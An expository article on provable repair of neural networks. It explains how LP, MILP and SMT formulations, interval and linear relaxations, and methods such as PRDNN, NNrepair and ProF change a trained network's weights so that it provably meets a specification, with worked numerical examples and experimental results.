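# Provable repair of neural networks and how far it scales

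## What it means to repair a network with a proof

Methods for provable repair of neural networks change the parameters of a trained network and prove that, on a stated set of inputs, the repaired network's outputs stay within stated limits. A neural network is a function, usually from a long list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) to a short one (a score for each possible label). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The field grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. The Davis Automated Reasoning Group at the University of California, Davis, which developed several of the methods, adds to its definition the aim of changing the network as little as possible.

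Networks usually need repair because a fault turns up after training. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start with SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. It correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes, but under 19% of a collection of photographs that commonly mislead such classifiers. Retraining takes days or weeks, the original data may be gone, and the retrained network may have new faults. Two other methods are also used to correct faults: fine-tuning, which continues training on the faulty examples, and knowledge editing, which rewrites selected weights of a language model to change a fact. Their results are tested on samples, whereas provable repair proves that the correction holds.

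### Networks, activation patterns and linear regions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. In the notation of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a unit computes

h = σ(w · h_prev + b)

where h_prev is the list of outputs of the previous layer, the weights w and the bias b are parameters, and σ is an activation function. The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max{0, u}. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

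A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show nearly everything that matters here:

y = v1·ReLU(x) + v2·ReLU(x−1), with v1 = 1 and v2 = −1.

An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are active for it. For x between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and y = v1·x. Above 1 both are active, and y = (v1 + v2)·x − v2. Each of these intervals is a linear region, a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. On each region the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With more inputs the linear regions become polytopes, flat-sided shapes that generalise polygons, and there can be a great many of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results under which a network with m units divides an n-dimensional piece of its input space into on the order of mⁿ regions.

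### Specifications and the repair problem

A specification pairs a set of inputs with the outputs allowed on them. A point specification covers a finite list of inputs. For SqueezeNet, it would list the misclassified photographs and require the correct label to score at least as high as any other label on each one.

A region specification covers every input in a continuous set. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network that classifies handwritten digits must give the correct label to every image on the straight line between a clean image and the same image under fog, which covers every intermediate thickness of fog. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network must advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is farther away than a set distance and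 slower than a set speed.

These methods express the allowed outputs as linear inequalities that must all hold. "The correct label scores highest" can be written this way, but "either of these two advisories is acceptable" can't, because it requires only one of two alternatives to hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur had this problem with an ACAS Xu property, so they replaced it with a stricter one that required, at each point, whichever of the two advisories the faulty network already scored higher.

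Write θ for the original parameters, θ′ for the repaired ones and N for the function that the network computes. For input sets X₁, …, Xₖ with output constraints Aᵢ and bᵢ, the repair problem is

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to Aᵢ·N(x; θ′) ≤ bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ and every i.

In a point specification, each Xᵢ holds a single input. The repair set contains the inputs whose outputs the repair must correct. A user may also list a preserved set of inputs on which the network must keep its present output. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) adds a distinction, recurrent throughout the field, between repairs that attach new parts to the network and architecture-preserving repairs, which change only parameter values.

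The bars in the formula stand for a measure of size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L∞ norm takes the largest one. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, minimises the L1 norm of the changes to the final layer's weights and biases. Size is a stand-in for how much the network's behaviour changes, which is harder to write down. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues aimed to remove the bad behaviour and leave the rest unaffected. A small change in the weights tends to mean a small change in behaviour, but the formula doesn't enforce this.

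### Why repair is harder than verification

Verification is a simpler problem than repair. The weights are known, and the task is to determine whether any input in the set produces a forbidden output. Because the weights are constants, the input to each unit is a weighted sum of unknowns and therefore linear. The only complication is that each ReLU can be on or off, but this is enough to make the problem co-NP-complete (Wurm, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, 2026), so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Good tools exist nonetheless. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) cites an annual competition of efficient verifiers, while describing provable editing as still a challenge.

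In repair the weights are unknowns too, and successive layers multiply them, so a network with ten layers can multiply ten unknowns together. Let w be the weight from x into the first hidden unit of the small network, so that the unit computes ReLU(w·x); until now w was 1. At x = 1 and for positive w, the output is v1·w, and a requirement such as y ≤ 0.8 becomes v1·w ≤ 0.8. The pairs (0.5, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.5) both satisfy this, but their midpoint, (1.05, 1.05), gives about 1.10 and does not. Solvers for linear constraints rely on the midpoint of two solutions also being a solution, so they cannot handle even one product of unknowns.

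Wurm shows that the products make the problem hard even without ReLUs. He considers networks whose units only add up weighted inputs. When the weights are known, the standard verification questions about such networks are all linear programs, which are easy to solve. When each weight may vary within an interval, deciding whether some setting of the weights produces a given output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It stays that hard however narrow the intervals are relative to the size of the network. His proof fixes the input at the single value 1, so it is in effect about repairing one point. The proof also requires some parameters to be shared by two connections, which is routine in convolutional image networks.

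Region specifications complicate repair further, because the question becomes "do there exist weights such that for all inputs …?", and checking even one candidate set of weights is a full verification problem. Wurm places repair at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above verification, if the changed weights must come from a finite grid of values. If they may take any real value, his proven upper bound is a class outside that hierarchy. He conjectures, but does not prove, that both classifications are tight.

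ReLUs also make repair difficult. If the second unit of the small network changes from ReLU(x−1) to ReLU(2x−1), its slope doubles where it is active, but the boundary between the linear regions also moves from 1 to 0.5, so an input at 0.7 falls under a different formula. The same weights set both the slopes and the places where the slopes change, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling. Repairing only one layer avoids the products of weights, but it remains NP-hard because inputs can switch formulas in this way.

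### Solvers and bounds

Practical methods give something up to remove the products and the jumps, and that choice determines which solver they can use.

A linear program (LP) minimises a linear expression under linear inequalities. Solvers handle LPs in polynomial time, and commercial solvers can handle very large instances. An LP can minimise the L1 norm of the changes by using a variable t for each change Δ, with t ≥ Δ and t ≥ −Δ, and minimising the sum of the t's. A quadratic program (QP) keeps the linear constraints but minimises a quadratic expression. It is also tractable when that expression is the sum of squared changes. A QP does not allow products of unknowns in its constraints, so it cannot include v1·w ≤ 0.8.

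A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) restricts some variables to whole numbers, which makes either-or conditions expressible. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output h. With a variable a that is either 0 or 1, the four constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1−a)

describe the ReLU exactly: a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. Every ReLU that could go either way costs one such variable, and the number of combinations doubles each time. As Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains, a ReLU whose input provably keeps one sign over the whole region needs none, so a cheap preliminary bound on z can save a lot of search.

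Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accept logical formulas over real numbers directly. The ReLU becomes two implications (if z > 0 then h = z; if z ≤ 0 then h = 0), and the solver either finds values that make the whole formula true or proves that there are none. Wurm's result on interval-valued weights shows that if the weights in a verification problem are also made variables, the problem has in general no polynomial-size MILP encoding unless the complexity classes NP and ∃ℝ (the class of the polynomial-system problem above) are equal.

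Interval bound propagation avoids search. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. In a weighted sum, an input's lower limit contributes to the sum's lower limit if its weight is positive and to the sum's upper limit if its weight is negative, and the reverse holds for the input's upper limit. In Albarghouthi's example, 3x + 2y with x in [5, 10] and y in [20, 30] has limits [55, 90]. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) illustrates how the true set of reachable values deforms into a complicated shape as it passes through the layers, while each layer's limits form a box that always contains it.

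The boxes can be far too large, because intervals don't capture how values relate to one another. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] the interval calculation yields [−1, 1]. A relaxation replaces a network's exact behaviour with a larger, simpler set, as the intervals do here. Tighter relaxations bound each ReLU by sloping lines. Ma and colleagues use k·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z−l)/(u−l), where k may be any number from 0 to 1, and propagate these lines back to the input.

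*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) applies the same terms to repair, where a sound method returns only networks that satisfy the specification and a complete one always finds a repair. Since most methods search only part of the parameters, completeness is best read as finding a repair whenever one exists in the method's search space.

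Completeness limits the size of the networks that can be verified. According to Ma and colleagues, solver-based complete verifiers can handle hundreds of units, while incomplete verifiers, which rely on relaxations, can handle around 100,000. Soundness is also limited, because the proofs usually concern real numbers, while computers use finite precision. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the reals were not robust at the level of bits.

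### A worked example

Return to y = v1·ReLU(x) + v2·ReLU(x−1) and require y ≤ 0.8 for all x in [0, 2]. The original network climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so it violates the requirement everywhere above x = 0.8. Only v1 and v2 may change, and the L1 norm measures the cost. (Sotoudeh and Thakur explain their own method on a close relative of this network.)

Suppose someone has noticed the fault only at x = 2. The output there is 2·v1 + v2, so a change in v1 has twice the effect of the same change in v2. The repair with the smallest total change lowers v1 by 0.1, to 0.9, which makes the output exactly 0.8. (A QP with squared changes would change both weights, giving v1 = 0.92 and v2 = −1.04.) The repair is guaranteed only at x = 2, because a proof about one point doesn't cover nearby inputs. Every input from about 0.89 up to, but not including, 2 still violates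 the limit. At x = 1, for example, the output is 0.9.

Exact region repair uses the linear regions. An affine function on an interval takes its largest value at an endpoint, so y ≤ 0.8 holds on all of [0, 2] precisely when it holds at 0, 1 and 2:

0 ≤ 0.8, v1 ≤ 0.8, 2·v1 + v2 ≤ 0.8.

Three inequalities, linear in the unknown weights, now replace infinitely many. The LP solution sets v1 to 0.8 and leaves v2 unchanged, for a total change of 0.2. This is the smallest change to v1 and v2 that repairs the whole interval, and it is twice as large as the change needed to repair the one point.

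Interval arithmetic instead bounds each term separately. For x in [0, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x−1) lies in [0, 1]. The first term is therefore at most 2·v1, reached at x = 2. The second, whose weight is negative, is at most 0, reached only when x ≤ 1. No single x achieves both maxima, but the interval calculation adds them anyway. The condition becomes 2·v1 ≤ 0.8, so the smallest repair sets v1 = 0.4, a change of 0.6. Changing v2 cannot help, since its term already contributes 0 to the bound.

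| Repair | v1 | Cost | y at 0.5 | y at 1 | y at 2 | Largest y on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Point x = 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Region, exact | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Region, intervals | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The interval repair is sound, but it is three times as large as necessary and leaves the output at no more than half the permitted value. Interval bounds also can't verify the exact repair, v1 = 0.8, because they give an upper bound of 1.6. This is a limitation of the interval relaxation, not of relaxation in general. Replacing ReLU(x−1) with the sloping lower line 0.8·(x−1) gives an upper bound of 0.8x − 0.8(x−1) = 0.8, which confirms the exact repair. A slope of 0 gives the interval bound again.

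The exact repair is also flawed, because it changes the outputs more than necessary. It lowers an acceptable output of 0.5 to 0.4 at x = 0.5, and it overshoots to 0.6 at x = 2. Setting v1 = 0.8 and v2 = −0.8 would change the parameters by a total of 0.4, twice as much, but would change the outputs less, because y would stay at 0.8 from x = 1 onwards. It would be better still to leave v1 and v2 alone and move the bias of the second unit from −1 to −0.8. The parameters would change by only 0.2, as in the exact repair, and the network would become min(x, 0.8) on this interval, which differs from the original only where the original was wrong. The search could not find this repair because it varied only v1 and v2. Simply adding the bias to the unknowns would not work, because moving it shifts the boundary between the linear regions from 1 to 0.8, and the check at 0, 1 and 2 is valid only while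 the boundaries stay fixed.

### Measures of a repair

The most basic measure is whether the repaired network satisfies the specification. A sound method returns only networks that satisfy it, so the informative figure is how often the method returns one before running out of time or memory.

Tao and colleagues define drawdown as the accuracy of the original network minus that of the repaired one, on a set of inputs that represents what the network had already learned. Generalization is the accuracy of the repaired network minus that of the original, on inputs that resemble the repair set but do not belong to it. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments with foggy digits, repair raised accuracy on foggy test images from 19.5% to 65.5%, a generalization of 46 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points, which is the drawdown. Both numbers come from test samples.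 The proof covers only the specification, so it does not limit the damage a repair can do elsewhere, and only these measurements would reveal that damage.

Time and memory matter because the solver's input grows quickly. Sotoudeh and Thakur's LP has one column for every weight in the repaired layer and one row for every output inequality at every point. Repairing a layer of a million weights on a thousand images with ten possible labels requires 9,000 rows and a million columns, or up to nine billion coefficients. When the repair covers a region of inputs, the points are the corners of the network's linear regions within it, and their number grows steeply with the dimension of the input.

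## Searching for the smallest change with exact solvers

A verifier searches for an input that makes a fixed network fail. Goldberger and colleagues instead hold the failing inputs constant and search for weights that correct the network's outputs on them. If only one layer may change, an unmodified verifier can run this search, and repeated calls to it find the smallest change to the weights.

### Repair as a verification query

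Suppose there is one faulty input and one layer to edit. The earlier layers keep their weights, so the values that reach the edited layer are constants that can be computed by running the network once. The only unknowns are the weight changes, which the edited layer multiplies by these constants and adds up. The later layers process the sums as usual. Goldberger and colleagues therefore build a second network whose inputs are the weight changes, and ask the verifier for inputs between −δ and δ that lead to an allowed output.

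In their example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs gives (−2, 2) on the input (3, 4), and the first output should be at least as large as the second. If w1 to w4 are the changes to the first layer's weights, the outputs become A − B and B − A, with

A = ReLU(3·w1 + 4·w3 − 5) and B = ReLU(3·w2 + 4·w4 + 2).

The verifier checks whether a given δ works, and a binary search finds the smallest δ that does. Here δ = 0.25 fails and δ = 0.5 succeeds. Further halving leads to 2/7, or about 0.29, where B drops to 0 and the two outputs tie at 0. For the first output to win outright, A has to be positive, which requires changes of more than 5/7. The smallest repairs generally lie on the edge of what the specification allows, so a user who wants a clear winner must specify a margin.

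With several faulty inputs, the verifier receives one copy of the network for each, and all copies share the same weight changes. The verifier's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the combined size of the copies. Finding the smallest L∞ change to the output layer is much easier because no ReLU follows it, which makes the problem an LP. In the example, the LP changes two output weights by 1 each, more than three times the change that sufficed in the hidden layer.

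Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on watermarks, which are images that a network's maker has trained it to mislabel so that they can later prove ownership. Removing a watermark is a repair problem because the image must get some other label while the weights change as little as possible. Their digit classifier had 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs, and they edited only the 1,500 output weights.

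| Watermarks removed | Average accuracy, L∞ (lowest) | Average accuracy, L1 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% (86%) | 94% (56%) |
| 2 | 79% (76%) | 90% (56%) |
| 5 | 59% (47%) | 86% (51%) |
| 25 | 9% (0.3%) | not run |
| 100 | 5% | not run |

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the solver moves nearly all the weights a little. The L1 norm favours large changes to very few weights, and in the plotted case only one weight changed. L1 repairs usually did less damage, but removing a single watermark cut accuracy to 56% in the worst case. Every one of these repairs was provably the smallest in its norm, so the size of a repair is a poor predictor of the harm it does. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) criticises the approach for this reason and adds the network's original training loss to the quantity the solver minimises. The repairs also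 had unintended effects, and one that targeted five watermarks removed 80 of the 100.

The L1 experiments stopped at five watermarks because the verifier became too slow. This limit is probably avoidable, because once each image has a fixed new label, the auxiliary variables t from the previous section turn the L1 problem into an LP too.

The second, harder test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks. Verification had found an input on which one of them violates a safety property. Goldberger and colleagues repaired the output layer for that input, ran the verifier again, added the new counterexample to the list of inputs to repair, and repeated the process. Each repair changed only one or two weights, by about 0.003 at most. They stopped the program after several days, while it was checking the third repair, so the network was proven correct only on the listed inputs and not for the whole property.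 The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests that the fault was widespread.

### Changing several layers

The verification query breaks down if two layers change. Let w5 be the change to an output weight in the example above. The first output then contains the term

(1 + w5) · ReLU(3·(1 + w1) + 4·(−2 + w3)),

in which w5 multiplies w1 and w3. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the product by guessing the values in between. They split the network at a hidden layer and choose, for each faulty input, the values that this layer should produce. The part before the split must now produce those values, and the part after it starts from them. Both parts have known inputs, so each is a one-layer repair that the earlier method can solve.

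Their toy network has one input, three hidden layers of two units and two outputs. On the input 1, its last hidden layer produces 10 and 1. The first output is their sum, 11, and the second is the negative of that sum, −11. The repair must make the second output exceed the first by at least 0.1. Hidden values are never negative, so changing only the hidden layers cannot make the second output larger than the first. The smallest one-layer repair therefore edits the output layer. It lowers the first output's weight on the hidden value 10 from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21 in the L1 norm, and the outputs become −11.1 and −11.

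For a two-layer repair, Refaeli and Katz split the network at the middle hidden layer, which produces 0.01 and 100, and require it to produce 0 and 100 instead. Changing one early weight from 0.01 to 0 achieves this and also removes the value of 10 later in the network. The output layer then has a much smaller difference to reverse, so raising one weight from −1 to 1.1 is enough. The total change is 2.11, and the outputs are 1 and 1.1.

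They point out that a different guess might give a smaller total, and one does. If the early weight rises from 0.01 to 0.046, the output weight that the one-layer repair changed can go from 1 to −1.046, for a total change of about 2.08. With a larger hidden value, each change in the output weight has more effect on the output, so that weight needs to move less.

Because there are infinitely many guesses, the tool, 3M-DNN, restricts them to a grid and returns the best repair it has found when time runs out, which makes it sound but incomplete. Refaeli and Katz tried random guesses, a greedy search that keeps moving to the neighbouring grid point that needs the smallest change, and Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less promising directions. Their digit classifier had six hidden layers of 20 units, and each search had 1,000 seconds. Over 100 repairs of one image each, the repaired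 networks had an average accuracy of 94.3% with either greedy or tree search and 68.7% with random guessing.

Letting the solver change a second layer helped very little. In 2,000 single-image repairs, the average L∞ change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and the average accuracies were 93.97% and 93.94%. With two images per repair, accuracy was 91.8% with two layers and 91.6% with one, and the worst repair by either method left 31% accuracy. The one-layer search usually finished within a minute. A single three-layer run with a one-hour limit changed weights by up to 0.25 and left 88.6% accuracy. Allowing changes to more layers can't make the smallest possible repair larger, so the 0.25 change reflects how much harder the search had become.

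### Repair as an integer program

A MILP can express the same one-layer problem directly. For one unit in the edited layer and one listed input, let p be the values arriving from the layer before, w and b the unit's present weights and bias, and Δ the unknown weight changes. If l < 0 < u are bounds on the unit's input z, the encoding adds a line for z to the ReLU constraints from the previous section:

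z = (w + Δ)·p + b
h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Everything is linear because p is constant. The line for z can become nonlinear in two ways. If the next layer's weights may also change, its line contains Δ′·h, a product of two unknowns. If the specification covers a region, p varies with the input, so Δ·p is also a product of two unknowns, even when only one hidden layer changes.

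This encoding can find the bias repair that the LP could not find in the previous section's worked example. The network is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1 + β), where β is the change to the bias and can range from −0.5 to 0.5. The repair must give y ≤ 0.8 at x = 1. At this input z = β and y = 1 − h, so h must be at least 0.2. Setting a = 0 forces h = 0, which is too small, so a must be 1. Then h = β, and the smallest solution is β = 0.2. This happens to repair the whole interval, although the MILP proves the result only at x = 1.

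Solving time depends heavily on how many binary variables tight bounds l and u can remove. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used such bounds to verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, because small changes to an image leave most units fixed as active or inactive. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of slightly altered ones, the average solving time on one network rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Repair benefits less from tight bounds because the weights vary too. If a unit receives a value of 1 from each of 32 others and every weight can change by up to 0.1, z can change by up to 3.2 in either direction. Every listed input also needs its own binary variables, since each has its own activation pattern.

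*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) applied this encoding to the controller of a lower-leg prosthesis. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units. It takes angles and angular velocities from sensors on the leg and outputs an ankle angle. The solver minimises the squared error on the training data plus the largest weight change, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. With 150 listed samples, a single hidden layer can require 4,800 binary variables.

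The repairs enforced a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on the speed at which it changes, and a rule that keeps thigh and ankle out of a harmful combination of positions. The third is an either-or condition, which binary variables can express. Solving took an average of 233, 112 and 480 seconds, respectively. On 2,000 held-out samples, the repairs removed 99%, 98% and 93% of the violations, while at most 0.2% of the previously safe samples became faulty. Fine-tuning took only 8 to 25 seconds and nearly matched the repair on the angle limit, but it removed only 72% of the violations of the either-or rule. Editing the output layer alone had no solution for the speed limit or the either-or rule. When a volunteer walked on the device for ten minutes with the repaired controllers, the limits on angle and speed held.

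Majd and colleagues note that the proof covers only the listed samples. Size also limited the method. With 256 units per hidden layer and 1,000 samples, the solver had not finished after ten hours, when they stopped it. The best repair it had found by then satisfied the constraint, but they had no proof that it was optimal. Freeing fewer units saved time. In a network with 64 units per layer, repairing ten units took 30 minutes instead of the six hours needed for the full layer, and the result came within 7% of the full layer's objective. However, some choices of ten units had no solution.

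### Choosing which weights to free

Trying every choice of weights is not practical. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a search that frees single weights first and then larger and larger sets. The number of possible sets grows rapidly with their size, and there are nearly 290 billion ways to choose five weights out of 512.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) scores the weights instead. A weight scores highly if it carries more signal, on average, for misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones. The SMT solver Z3 then computes new values for only the highest-scoring weights. For hidden layers, NNrepair finds an activation pattern that many correctly classified inputs of a class share, and requires the misclassified inputs to follow it. This fixes the sign of each unit involved, so the constraints are linear and don't need to include the rest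 of the network. In the paper's example, a unit with input 0.875 should be inactive. Changing one incoming weight by δ changes that input by 2.75·δ, so δ must be at most −0.32, and the solver returned −0.4.

With these simplifications, they repaired a 15-layer image classifier with 890,000 parameters. They repaired each of its ten classes separately. Z3 took less than a minute per class, but generating the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes. The output-layer repairs changed only five weights per class and used five faulty and five correct images. With more images of either kind, the constraints often had no solution.

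Repair improved this classifier only slightly, raising its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.16 percentage points. When an attacker had poisoned the training data, repair raised accuracy on images carrying the attacker's mark from 15.9% to about 19.7%. A smaller digit classifier improved far more on such images, from 10.4% to 55.9%, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 3.1 points.

The guarantee is also limited. When the repair is in the output layer, the solver ensures correct labels for the inputs it received. In a hidden layer, it ensures only that those inputs follow the pattern, which makes the right label likely. Usman and colleagues then combine the ten repaired versions by voting, averaging their changes or similar rules, which may not preserve what the solver proved about each version. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* accordingly lists NNrepair among the methods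 without guarantees.

### A MILP for whole regions

ProF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, guarantees individual fairness, which means that a decision must not change when only a protected attribute such as gender, race or age changes. In a looser version, the decision must also stay the same when other attributes differ slightly, such as by one working hour per week. The specification covers every such variant of each listed person, and in the looser version these variants form a continuous region.

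ProF first adjusts all layers except the last by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce an error measure. Here that measure includes the width of the bounds on the last hidden layer's values, so similar people end up with similar values. The guarantee comes only from the second step, in which a MILP edits the output layer.

The hidden values h vary over the region, so the output contains the product ΔW·h. Linear-programming duality removes it. For any fixed ΔW, the lowest output over the region is the solution of an LP. Every such LP has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value:

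min (W + ΔW)·h subject to A·(h, x) ≤ D
= max −λ·D subject to Aᵀλ = −(W + ΔW, 0), λ ≥ 0.

A and D describe the bounds on the input x and on h. The dual doesn't contain h, and ΔW appears in it only in linear equations. Any λ that satisfies these equations gives a valid lower bound on the output, so the MILP can solve for λ and ΔW together.

In this step ProF uses the sloping bounds from the previous section. In the paper's example, the output is 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2. Interval bounds allow both hidden values, h1 and h2, to reach 14, so keeping the output non-negative requires a total weight change of 0.129. The sloping bounds limit h1 + h2 to 19.6, so a total change of 0.098 is enough.

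The method needs one binary variable per listed person to select whether the decision is positive or negative for all variants of that person. The experiments used 100 binary variables, regardless of the network's size. The rest of the MILP is linear, but it grows with the width of the last hidden layer and the number of inputs.

The networks make yes-or-no decisions from tables of personal data, for example on income, credit or the risk of reoffending. They come from two earlier projects on fairness verification, Fairify and FairQuant, and the paper reports only that their numbers of layers and units vary. Before repair, 9.2% of the listed people had a variant that received a different decision. After repair, none did, and this result is proved.

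ProF reduced the share of people with an unfair variant from 10.56% to 0.43% across the full datasets, and from 4.79% to 0.33% among 100,000 random inputs. The paper reports these reductions, 95.93% and 93.16%, as its generalization figures. The best competing method achieved reductions of 71% and 73%. ProF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. These results show that a MILP can cover regions quickly when it edits only the output layer, but the networks are single-output classifiers trained on small datasets.

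### What is proved about hardness

The difficulty of repairing listed points depends on which weights may change. If only the output layer changes and the requirements are linear inequalities, the problem is a linear program and takes polynomial time. If only one hidden layer changes, the problem is NP-hard, as noted in the previous section. It is also in NP, because Goldberger and colleagues reduce it to searching for a counterexample in an ordinary network. If several layers change, the constraints contain products of unknown weights, which moves the problem into ∃ℝ, the harder class of polynomial systems.

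Wurm shows where the NP-hardness comes from by starting with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three literals. For n variables and m clauses, he builds a ReLU network with n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further nodes. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Any other input gives an output no higher than that of the 0-or-1 input it rounds to. Deciding whether the output can reach m is therefore the same as deciding whether all m clauses can be satisfied together.

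A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, but NP-hardness doesn't show that the problem needs exponential time. Claims that it does usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Wurm's network grows linearly with the formula, so the hypothesis would have implied an exponential lower bound for verification as well. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so lower bounds that rest on it are no longer justified. The refutation doesn't by itself speed up repair, because someone would first have to translate repair problems into 3-SAT without making them much larger.

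Other hardness results don't depend on that hypothesis. Wurm cites a theorem by Soltanalian that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on networks with small random perturbations to their weights, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The difficulty therefore isn't confined to contrived weights.

The running times above are the better guide to how long a solver will need on a particular network, since none of these theorems predicts that. The theorems do show which simplifications would help most. For listed points, Sotoudeh and Thakur can edit a hidden layer and still need only an LP, because they stop the weight changes from switching any ReLU on or off.

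## Adding parts to the network: decoupled networks and patches

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, keeps two copies of a network's weights, one that sets the boundaries between linear regions and one that sets the slopes within those regions. In an ordinary network the same weights control both, which makes hidden layers hard to repair. With separate copies, repairing a layer only requires solving a linear program. Two later methods, REASSURE and AdvRepair, leave the original weights unchanged and attach small extra networks that correct the output near each fault.

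### Separate weights for patterns and values

A decoupled network runs two copies of the original network on the same input. The first copy, the activation channel, processes the input in the usual way, but only to determine which ReLUs are active. The second, the value channel, produces the output. A unit in the value channel passes on its weighted sum if its counterpart in the activation channel is active and outputs zero otherwise, whatever the sign of its own sum. Before repair, both channels have the same weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

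PRDNN then changes one layer of the value channel. The activation channel keeps its weights, so no ReLU can switch. For a given input, the value channel is now a chain of weighted sums with known on-off switches, and only one link in the chain contains unknowns. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the output is

N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + J_x·Δ

where Δ lists the weight changes and J_x, the Jacobian, records how fast each output changes with each weight. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that holds for small changes. In a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size. The requirement A_x·N′(x; Δ) ≤ b_x is therefore linear in Δ, and an LP solver can find the smallest Δ in the L1 or L∞ norm.

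Take the small network from the worked example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1), with the limit y ≤ 0.8 on [0, 2]. In the value channel, let Δ1 and Δ2 be the changes to the weights into the two hidden units, and β the change to the second unit's bias. The boundary stays at 1, so

y = (1 + Δ1)·x for x from 0 to 1,
y = 1 + (Δ1 − Δ2)·x − β for x above 1.

Both lines are linear in the unknowns. In the ordinary network, β = 0.2 moved the boundary to 0.8 and repaired the whole interval, but in the decoupled network it lowers the output only above x = 1. The output therefore climbs to 1 and then drops abruptly to 0.8. Ordinary ReLU networks can't have such jumps because they are continuous. Fu and Li, who developed REASSURE, criticise decoupled networks for these jumps in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*.

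The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each value unit uses the tangent to the tanh curve at its counterpart's input, which again makes the output linear in the weights of any one layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if the LP has a solution, the repaired network satisfies the point specification with the smallest possible change to that layer. If it has no solution, no change to that layer can satisfy the specification. The running time is polynomial in the number of output inequalities and the number of weights in the layer, whereas the same repair in an ordinary network is NP-hard.

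These theorems apply to one layer of the value channel, and an ordinary network may have a repair that the decoupled one lacks. If β is the only unknown in the example, the LP finds no repair for the interval.

### From regions to corners

Because the activation channel never changes, the repaired network has the same linear regions as the original. Checking each region's corners is then enough, as with the endpoints in the worked example. So PRDNN lists the linear regions inside the specified set, collects their corners, and repairs the corners as a point specification.

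A corner that two linear regions share goes on the list twice, once with each region's activation pattern, because the repaired network's output may jump there. In the small network, the list is 0, 1 from the left, 1 from the right, and 2. Changing Δ1 to −0.2 satisfies the limit at all four points and is the smallest L1 repair. This gives the same function as the exact repair in the worked example.

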